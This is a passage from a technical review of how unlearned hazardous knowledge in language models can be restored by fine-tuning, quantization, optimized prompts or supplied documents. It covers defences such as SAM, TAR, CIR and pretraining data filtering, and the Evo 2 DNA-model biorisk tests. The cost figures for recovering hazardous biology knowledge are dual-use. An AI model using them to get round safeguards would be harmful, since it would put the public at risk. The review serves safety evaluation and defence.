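Only the random birthdays have a control. A Llama 3 model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, which is slightly above chance, as expected from the best of several runs on 157 questions. Deeb and Roger take this to confirm that the birthdays in T reveal almost nothing about those in V. In the other three sets, a related fact might occasionally help, although it is hard to see how the year of one event would reveal the year of another.

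They also tested whether the attack recovers knowledge that is certain to remain in the model after unlearning. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 35%, while accuracy on birthdays the model was meant to keep stayed at 82%. The attack brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83%.

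On the birthdays in the main experiment, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly all of these questions correctly, those rates are about what the control scored, so the attack recovered little or nothing. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. They warn that benchmarks built on facts taught by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. This warning applies to TOFU and to any method tested mainly on it.

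The attack can also fail to recover knowledge that remains in the model. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not bring back the rest. The design also cannot test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because a skill does not divide into independent facts.

### Many methods against many attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, which is very little training for teaching a model a field from scratch.

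They also tested whether attacks that change the model can stand in for prompts that nobody has tried yet. The success of these attacks predicted the success of prompt attacks that the team had held back, and tended to overestimate it. Relearning tests are therefore useful even for closed models, whose weights no attacker will see. A developer cannot list every jailbreak that users will invent, but it can fine-tune its own model for a few steps and treat the result as a rough upper estimate of what prompts might extract. The relation is statistical, so a new jailbreak could still extract more.

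The widest recent comparison is *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, by Ataee and Triantafillou (September 2026). They ran twelve unlearning methods on four models and put eleven of the methods through the same relearning attack. The attack made five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, with a limit of 500 gradient steps. The table shows accuracy in percent on Llama-3.1-8B before and after the attack. General ability is the score on MMLU without the subjects closest to WMDP, Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

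| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | Cybersecurity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 25.9 → 44.1 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 25.6 → 44.2 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 27.6 → 42.9 | 62.9 → 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 → 69.7 | 27.3 → 42.5 | 60.8 → 65.1 |
| DPO | 64.1 → 69.8 | 39.3 → 45.3 | 64.1 → 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 | 26.8 → 28.7 |
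| Gradient difference | 24.7 → 27.2 | 26.6 → 24.4 | 24.0 → 25.7 |

Averaged over the two hazardous fields, RMU regained 27 points, Adaptive-RMU 30, NPO 16 and DPO 6. NPO and DPO regained less because they had removed less to begin with, not because they resisted better. All five models ended within about two points of the original in both fields.

Models unlearned with gradient ascent or gradient difference regained almost nothing, but only because unlearning had reduced their general ability to near guessing, where it stayed after the attack. Ranking the methods by how little knowledge returned would put these two first, so a relearning result needs a measure of general ability beside it.

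The experiment has no control model that never learned the material, and the biology forget set includes papers that the WMDP experts used to write their questions, so some of the 50 documents may have contained answers. Two results suggest that this mattered little. The scores returned to the original level and stopped there, as expected if the training uncovered old knowledge. The same attack also raised biology scores by less than one point on three models that the unlearning methods had hardly changed. Those models are an imperfect control because they still had most of the knowledge in the documents, but they show that the attack adds little beyond the original level.

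Ataee and Triantafillou also estimated how much each method had changed the model's sensitivity to hazardous text, using the size of the gradients the text produces. Across the eleven models, those with larger changes tended to recover more knowledge (rank correlation 0.65). This is partly because a model that had not changed had no lost knowledge to recover, but it also means that a large internal change is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

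The results on the other models are less consistent. Gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's general ability to about the level of guessing, but relearning still raised its hazardous-knowledge score by 17 points, so a collapsed model can sometimes recover what it lost. The results on Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, show little about relearning at scale, because most methods failed to unlearn anything on it. Its biology score was 83.0% after RMU, compared with 81.5% for the original. The paper lists one group of settings for each method, and these may not have suited a model of this size. Most of the controlled evidence on relearning still comes from models of about eight billion parameters or fewer.

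### What the attacker saves

Someone who has the hazardous texts could teach them to any model, so relearning from the whole forget set may seem to show nothing about unlearning. But one can still compare how quickly an unlearned model and one that never knew the subject improve. If S(k) is a model's score after k steps of fine-tuning, the attacker's gain from the leftover knowledge is

gain(k) = S_unlearned(k) − S_never trained(k)

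If the gain is zero at every k, unlearning has worked as well as leaving the material out of training. If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge in a few steps and a model never trained on it needs thousands, unlearning has given almost no protection. In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, the gain after 30 steps was 40 points. Ataee and Triantafillou likewise wanted to measure how easily the behaviour returns, so they kept their attack small. They concede that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

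*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 2 on the TOFU forget set and compared them with a model retrained without that data. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers recovered the facts rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining. *BLADE* reports that its own method and the closest rival both performed worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

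*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to the standard. It fine-tunes models on a random tenth of the forget set and scores them on how little of an answer they need to reproduce the rest, with a higher score meaning they need less. An oracle model's score stayed low throughout. With the usual weight updates, RMU's score rebounded sharply. NPO's ended lowest of the methods, and it stayed close to the oracle's when the researchers combined NPO with updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole.

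Comparisons like these are practical for facts added by fine-tuning, but for WMDP they require a model pretrained without the hazardous material, such as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained.

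## Explanations of why knowledge returns, and methods built on them

A few gradient steps can restore knowledge that took a whole pretraining run to learn, so unlearning must leave the weights at a point from which training can quickly recover it. Researchers have explained this in three main ways. The unlearned weights may be too close to the original ones. They may be at a point where a small change to the weights has a large effect. Or unlearning may mainly alter the parts of the activations that fine-tuning repairs fastest. Each explanation has led to a method meant to withstand relearning.

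### Distance from the original weights

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) experimented on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, which gave them a true oracle model. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and then had it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures, which a model usually gets wrong unless it has trained on them. Typical pictures would not have been a useful test, because the oracle model recognises those too.

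The oracle model classified just under half of the forgotten pictures correctly, and unlearning brought the original model down to about the same level. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, left the oracle model's accuracy on those pictures unchanged. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in models unlearned with SCRUB or with Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes activations on the forget set away from their original direction. The influence of the forgotten pictures was therefore still in those models' weights.

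To find out what made some methods more resistant than others, the team measured how far each had moved the weights:

d = ‖θ_u − θ₀‖

θ₀ is the original weights, θ_u is the unlearned weights, and d is the Euclidean distance between them. Methods whose unlearning was easily reversed had moved the weights only a little, and methods with a larger d generally resisted relearning better.

They also looked at what lies between the two models by mixing their weights:

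θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ_u

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from the original model into the unlearned one. Along the path from the original model to the oracle model, the loss rises steeply and then falls, a pattern researchers call a barrier. The path to the SCRUB model has no barrier. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) applies the same idea to paths between two unlearned models. It also counts a sudden fall in the loss on the forget set as a barrier, because the fall means the forgotten material reappears along the path.

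One method that Siddiqui and colleagues tested deliberately creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models. However, it left the weights fairly close to the original and resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them far. The researchers conclude that distance predicts resistance to relearning better than a barrier does.

They then built two methods that aim for distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to every weight and trains the damaged model on the retain set. The other method, Weight Dist Reg, minimises

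L = L_retain(θ) − γ · ‖θ − θ₀‖

where γ sets how hard training pushes the weights away from θ₀. Neither method trains on the forget set. The model moves away from its old weights, and training then rebuilds only what the retain set contains. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

That loss would probably be much greater for a language model. A retain set of 49,500 images is nearly all of an image classifier's training data. The retain sets that researchers use for language models are a tiny part of the pretraining text, so training on them could not restore most of what a large change to the weights would destroy.

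Some evidence suggests that unlearned language models also stay too close to their original weights. Developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding alone restored unlearned knowledge in language models. The suspected reason is that unlearning changes each weight so little that the old and new values round to the same number. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their own image classifiers.

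Distance between the old and new weights cannot be a complete explanation, however. Reordering the units within a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, can move the weights far from their old values without changing the network's outputs, so the model keeps all its knowledge. A large distance therefore helps only if the change also removes knowledge.

### Sharpness of the loss

The forget loss is sharp where a small change to the weights changes it a lot. If unlearning leaves a model at such a point, a small change to its weights is enough to undo the unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found that NPO leaves a model at a sharp point. They aimed to flatten the loss around that point with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models do better on unfamiliar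 data.

They treat unlearning as a contest. The developer chooses weights θ, and an attacker then changes them by some amount δ, no longer than ρ, to raise the forget loss as far as possible:

minimise over θ: [largest value of L_forget(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + α · L_retain(θ)

The attacker's best small step is to go straight uphill for a distance ρ. Training can therefore approximate the worst case with one extra gradient calculation, and the quantity it minimises on the forget set is roughly

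L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

The second term is ρ times the steepness of the landscape at θ. Suppose two unlearned models both have a forget loss of 0.2, but the steepness is 2 in one and 50 in the other. With the team's value of ρ = 0.01, the models score 0.22 and 0.70, so training favors the flatter model although both have forgotten equally well.

The team tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 to 60 texts from the forget set and averaged the results over five random draws. The table gives accuracy in percent. The original model scores about 64 on biology and 58 on MMLU.

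| Method | MMLU | Biology, unlearned | After one pass over 20 texts | After one pass over 60 texts | After three passes over 20 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

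SAM clearly slowed recovery with NPO and gradient difference. After one pass over 20 texts, the NPO model with SAM had regained only four points. After 60 texts it had regained about three quarters of what it had lost, so even this very small attack removed most of the protection. The two methods that gained most from SAM had also lost about 14 points on MMLU before any attack.

The RMU model kept its general ability but became only three to five points more resistant to relearning. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU changes three layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Simulating the attack on the first seven layers instead of those three made the model more resistant.

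On MUSE, a benchmark about forgetting books and news articles, SAM also prevented only a small part of the recovery. In the Harry Potter test, the score for word-for-word reproduction was 99.6 before unlearning and zero after it. Relearning raised it to 67.5 with NPO and to 58.4 with NPO and SAM. On BBC news, the score was 58.3 before unlearning, and relearning brought it back to 56.6 with NPO and to 51.5 with NPO and SAM.

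SAM also helped against prompt-based attacks. An optimized prefix of the kind Łucki and colleagues had used restored much of the NPO model's accuracy but none of the SAM version's. The researchers found that plain NPO had barely changed the original model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. SAM reduced this shallowness, which Qi and colleagues also found in refusal training.

### Training against a simulated attacker

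SAM guards against an attacker who takes one short step, but real attackers take many, so a natural extension is to simulate the fine-tuning itself. According to Fan and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues did this in 2024 with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which uses meta-learning to train a model for how it will behave after further training.

TAR starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. At each step it makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and checks how well the copy now answers. If A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, the aim is

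minimise over θ: L_resist(A(θ)) + α · L_retain(θ)

L_resist is low when the attacked copy's predictions are still close to uniform, as in MaxEnt. L_retain keeps the model's activations near those of the model TAR started from. Computing exactly how θ affects A(θ) through a whole fine-tuning run would take too much compute, so TAR uses an approximation.

TAR's developers reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards from language models even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues added TAR to image classifiers already unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or Weight Distortion, and it gave none of them extra resistance to relearning. Adding Weight Dist Reg to the SCRUB and Circuit Breakers models instead helped substantially. These results do not refute the one on language models, because TAR was not designed for classifiers with a few million weights and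 the team had to choose new layers and settings for it.

A more general weakness of the design is that the model is trained to resist only the simulated attacks. Training against an attacker who updates all the weights does not ensure resistance to one who uses LoRA, a different learning rate, or far more steps. A developer can add more attacks to the simulation, but each one increases the compute needed for training, and the attacker can still choose a different method after training ends.

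### Dominant and minor components

The explanations so far concern the weights, but Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the MLP output at every layer. At each layer, these activations form a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The spread along the k-th direction, v_k, is its variance σ_k².

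A few dominant components account for nearly all the variance and reflect what many texts share, such as topic and grammar. Each of the thousands of minor components accounts for very little and reflects details specific to individual texts.

For each component, the researchers measured how much of the change made by unlearning a relearning attack reversed:

recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

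The vectors h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and the angle brackets pick out the part along v_k. A value of 1 means complete reversal. In the experiments, unlearning changed mostly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The smaller changes along minor components largely survived. The pattern also appeared with LoRA, and it was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the MLPs' outputs until they are at right angles to the original ones.

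They then derived this pattern mathematically. If one approximates the model as linear in small changes to its weights, and if the attacker's text resembles the forget set, the change that unlearning makes along a component grows with the component's variance, and after T steps of relearning

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where c is a constant. Suppose c · σ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component. After 30 steps the attack has reversed 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, the same 30 steps reverse 3%, and reaching 95% takes 3,000 steps. Unlearning therefore concentrates its effect where an attacker can undo it most cheaply.

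The method built on this, Minor Component Unlearning or MCU, removes the dominant part of each activation before computing the forget loss:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

The sum runs over the average activation and the largest few components. Combined with RMU, the forget loss becomes

L_forget = ‖P(h) − c·u‖²

with RMU's scale c and random direction u. Training can no longer lower the loss by moving activations along the dominant components, so it has to use the minor ones.

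Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's method, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and the model is then tested on the rest. They also tested MCU combined with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025. CIR filters the dominant components out of each weight update, while MCU changes the loss. The table shows accuracy before and after relearning. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology.

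| Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.7 → 57.7 | 29.2 → 61.9 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR and SAM | 24.7 → 49.2 | 24.2 → 33.0 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
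| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by one to four points, much less than expected from the theory. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU added to it. The best combinations also preserved general ability, scoring about 64.5 on MMLU compared with 65.1 for the original model, while plain RMU and MLP Breaking lost several points or more.

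A control experiment suggests that the dominant directions matter. When the researchers removed 32 random directions instead, MLP Breaking with CIR recovered to 37.6 on cybersecurity, about the same as with no directions removed, compared with 31.6 when they removed the dominant ones.

These results are uncertain, partly because the test sets were small. The team used 203 filtered questions on cybersecurity and 144 on biology, and held back a fifth of each, or about 41 and 29 questions. They also chose how many components to remove partly by how low accuracy stayed after relearning, which favours their method. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 36.7 with two directions removed, which was worse than removing none, and 24.3 with four removed. Swings of that size suggest that differences of a few points mean little.

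The test may also unfairly favour MCU because, as Deeb and Roger noted, it can miss facts that a method has hidden in separate places. MCU targets components that, according to its theory, carry details of individual texts, so retraining the model on four fifths of the facts would do little to restore the rest. A low score on the held-back questions could then mean either that the facts are gone or that they are still there but each must be restored separately.

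Xiao and colleagues tried one stronger attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on the four fifths. The knowledge removed by gradient ascent returned completely. MLP Breaking with CIR reached 35.8 on cybersecurity, but only 28.7 with MCU added. This attack also does not use the held-back facts, so it leaves the same question open. The team did not test jailbreaks or quantization.

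### One account or three

The explanations mostly describe the same fact. Xiao and colleagues' analysis of CIR contains a formula that brings them together. Treat the original weights as the bottom of a bowl, where the loss on the hazardous text is lowest. Unlearning moves the weights some distance up the side, and relearning lets them roll back. If e(0) is the displacement in a given direction after unlearning, the amount left after T steps of relearning is

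e(T) ≈ e(0) · exp(−η · λ · T)

where η is the attacker's learning rate and λ the curvature, or how steeply the bowl curves in that direction. A developer can make e(0) larger, which is what Weight Dist Reg does. Or the developer can put the displacement where λ is small, which is what CIR does, and MCU has a similar aim, because curvature is higher along directions in which the activations vary more. SAM works at the other end of the path. It flattens the forget loss around the unlearned model, so each early step of an attack undoes less.

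The formula also suggests why SAM's protection runs out. SAM only protects against weight changes shorter than ρ, and an attacker who trains for longer moves the weights further than that. The bowl approximation also fails when a barrier separates the two models, as it does for an oracle model. The formula doesn't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that needs more steps to get it back. Extremely slow recovery may be enough in practice, but it isn't removal as the privacy researchers define it.

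Under this explanation, there is a trade-off between robustness and general ability, and the 2026 method *BLADE* is a clear example. It is designed to damage the model as little as possible, so it freezes the original weights and trains only LoRA adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model. Before each forgetting step, it repairs the model with a few training steps on the retain set. It also applies a penalty that rises whenever the retain loss exceeds a budget and falls back only slowly.

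The method worked well by ordinary measures. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, word-for-word reproduction fell to zero, and the model kept nearly all the related knowledge it was meant to retain. Training all the weights instead of the adapters lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.658 to 0.306. On TOFU, the method also held up well against rephrased questions, jailbreaks and optimized suffixes.

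The method's developers acknowledge that relearning still weakens it. They suspect that training moves the weights just far enough to remove traces of the forgotten text, "without an adversarial safety margin". This is close to the distance explanation. The adapters that protect general ability also limit how far the model can move. The developers point out that disabling the adapters restores the original model, which is convenient for correcting mistakes. A company releasing the weights would have to merge the adapters into them first, or anyone could disable the adapters and recover the original model.

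### Tests by other researchers

Independent researchers have tested SAM, TAR and CIR at least once each. SAM did worse than in its developers' experiments. Xiao and colleagues found that after relearning, a model unlearned with NPO and SAM scored 57.7 on cybersecurity, slightly above the original model, so SAM gave no protection there. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 61.9 with SAM and 66.7 without it, still close to the original model's 64.0.

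The two studies are consistent because SAM delays recovery, and Xiao and colleagues' attack ran long enough to overcome the delay. Fan and colleagues' attack made at most three passes over 20 texts, or one pass over 60. Xiao and colleagues' attack made 100 passes over four fifths of the forget material and used the best smoothed score reached during the attack. Combined with CIR, SAM sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes not at all. With MLP Breaking, for example, it lowered the cybersecurity score from 37.2 to 28.5 but slightly raised the biology score.

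TAR gave no benefit in the one outside test described here, though that test used a very different kind of model. The evidence for MCU and the weight-distance methods comes from the teams that proposed them, and the weight-distance evidence is limited to image classifiers. But an ambitious version of the distance idea, which trains fresh weights to imitate the unlearned model, has results on language models.

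CIR has the best record. Paired with MLP Breaking, it limited recovery on cybersecurity and biology in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. In the last two models, accuracy after relearning ranged from 30.3% to 41.7%. CIR barely slowed the attack on either subject when it was paired with RMU. All of these results come from one team, which was building on CIR, and were measured on the same few dozen held-out questions.

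## Models that never learned the material

Most relearning experiments on hazardous knowledge lack a control model that never had the knowledge. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that no unlearning method can remove a subject better than never training on it. Developers can come close to this standard by filtering the training data, but any filter misses some documents.

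Filtering cannot change a finished model, so a developer who wants a filtered version has to pretrain again. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end GPUs, and the computing contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. The models were small, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Pretraining a leading model twice would cost far more. That is one reason to look for cheaper substitutes, such as training a new model to imitate an unlearned one. For a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway, the only extra cost is the filter.

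### The filter

The filter has two stages. To build the first, the team used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. A document passes if it contains fewer than two of these terms. This simple text search cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents.

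In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to be hazardous and rejects any above about 1%. The forget set contains only scientific papers, but the same knowledge can also appear in lectures or exams. The team had a language model rewrite the papers in those forms and trained the classifier on the rewritten versions too. Building both stages and running them on all the data took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model.

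The first stage is deliberately overcautious. In a test on scientific papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter uses this stage alone and discards every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining text. The weak filter does the same for the pretraining text, but adds the classifier in the final stage of training, which uses 50 billion tokens and includes extra scientific text. In that final stage, the weak filter discards 5.0% of the documents and the strong filter discards 9.4%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

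The table shows their accuracy in percent. Robust MCQA and Verified Cloze are the stricter question sets that the team made from the WMDP biology questions. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | All WMDP biology | Robust MCQA | Verified Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
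| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models score near chance on Verified Cloze. They score nine or ten points above chance on Robust MCQA, which may reflect shortcuts for choosing between options or some remaining knowledge. To test whether filtering had merely left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 documents of harmless multiple-choice practice. Each gained only about two points on Robust MCQA.

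General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering helps. The researchers' claim of no apparent damage covers only subjects outside biology, and a filter this broad could well leave a model knowing less ordinary biology.

The gap between the models is also small, since the unfiltered model beats guessing on Verified Cloze by only 11 points. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a weak model from learning a small amount of hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would work on a much stronger model that would otherwise learn far more.

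### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the WMDP biology forget set. They went through its 24,453 documents twice, for about 10,000 gradient steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA.

The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning better than every other model in the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that they resist more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. This result provides a control that earlier WMDP experiments lacked. In those experiments, unlearned models regained most of their accuracy within a few dozen steps, often after training on much less relevant text. If thousands of steps on texts that include the questions' source papers do not teach a filtered model the subject, a few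 dozen steps can hardly have taught it to the unlearned models. Most of the knowledge they regained must therefore have been in their weights already. The comparison is loose, because the earlier studies used more capable models, which may learn faster.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gives cleaner evidence. About 12,000 steps on Wikitext left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, so the training uncovered no hidden knowledge. Łucki and colleagues proposed this test for unlearning, and RMU and similar methods had failed versions of it.

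For comparison, the team used Circuit Breakers, which Che and colleagues had found the most resistant to tampering, and a version of it that adds latent adversarial training. In this training, the developer fine-tunes the model while disturbing its activations to bring out the unwanted answers. The team left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and others had found that it resists fine-tuning poorly.

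Before any fine-tuning, filtering and Circuit Breakers did about equally well. Circuit Breakers gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave lower scores on Verified Cloze. Circuit Breakers also held up better when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt, while filtering held up better on average against an optimized prefix. But fine-tuning on Wikitext quickly undid Circuit Breakers and had no effect on the filtered models.

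Filtering did worse only against an attack that disturbed the activations directly. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. The researchers suspect it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to solved questions placed in the prompt.

Besides withholding the material, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the forget set, one with errors a layperson would miss and one with glaring errors, and mixed them into the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and fine-tuning on the corrupted texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers guess that even false texts about biology made the models better at spotting plausible answer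 options.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but not for a determined attacker. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers say anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, and cite the more than $200,000 that WMDP cost. But that sum also paid for WMDP's questions, and its biology texts are published papers. A knowledgeable attacker could probably assemble similar texts for less, though a novice would struggle to choose them.

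Filtering seems to work less well on harmful tendencies than on scientific knowledge. Other researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group's models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They propose that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise information, while scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can find. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

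### Information in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, each of which a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A search tool that fetched the right paper would have the same effect.

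Filtered models with Circuit Breakers resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract, because Circuit Breakers disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. So no tested safeguard protects an open-weight model against someone who has both its weights and the documents.

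How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker has to supply. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model adds little. The weakness can even be useful in a closed model, because the provider could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users.

Shumailov and colleagues argued a stronger version of this point a year earlier and coined the word "ununlearning" for restoring lost knowledge through the prompt. Their example is a model that has lost the concept of a tiger but still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user who defines a tiger as a big striped cat can get it to reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove the concept of stripes, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. They see the same problem with weapons,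 since a model that was never trained on the word "bomb" may still know enough chemistry to work out how to make one from a description.

If they are right, even a model trained on perfectly filtered data needs a separate check on what users ask and what the model answers. They expect such checks to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context that the checks do not see. Their argument does not apply to unlearning for privacy.

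The two groups describe somewhat different dangers. In the test with abstracts, the model only has to read the answer in the prompt. In the tiger example, the user supplies a definition and the model works out the rest. The second danger is more serious because it would help an attacker who knows very little, but *UnUnlearning* illustrates it with examples and reports no experiment. How serious it is depends on how well a model reasons and on how much of the dangerous subject follows from ordinary science. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak to show what a model that reasons well could reconstruct.

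### The test of Evo 2

Filtering did much worse in Evo 2, an open-weight model that learned to predict DNA sequences instead of text. To limit misuse, its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to see whether an attacker could give the 7-billion-parameter version the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

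In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viruses of a single genus, a group of closely related species, but held one species back. They measured the model's perplexity on the missing species, a number that rises as a model predicts a sequence less well. In both genera of human viruses they tested, perplexity fell to the level of harmless DNA from the model's own training data within 50 steps, which took 0.72 GPU-hours.

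Recovery was much weaker when a whole genus was held out and the model was trained on the rest of its family. In one family, 1,000 training steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it stayed above the harmless level. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Another test measured how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 16 datasets, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on viral genomes, which took 28.9 GPU-hours. The fine-tuned model nearly matched ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

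The researchers could also skip the fine-tuning. A linear probe on the original Evo 2's activations reached 0.159 after training on 5,600 measured mutations. A similar probe, trained on 37 examples, predicted how deadly influenza strains are to mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46.

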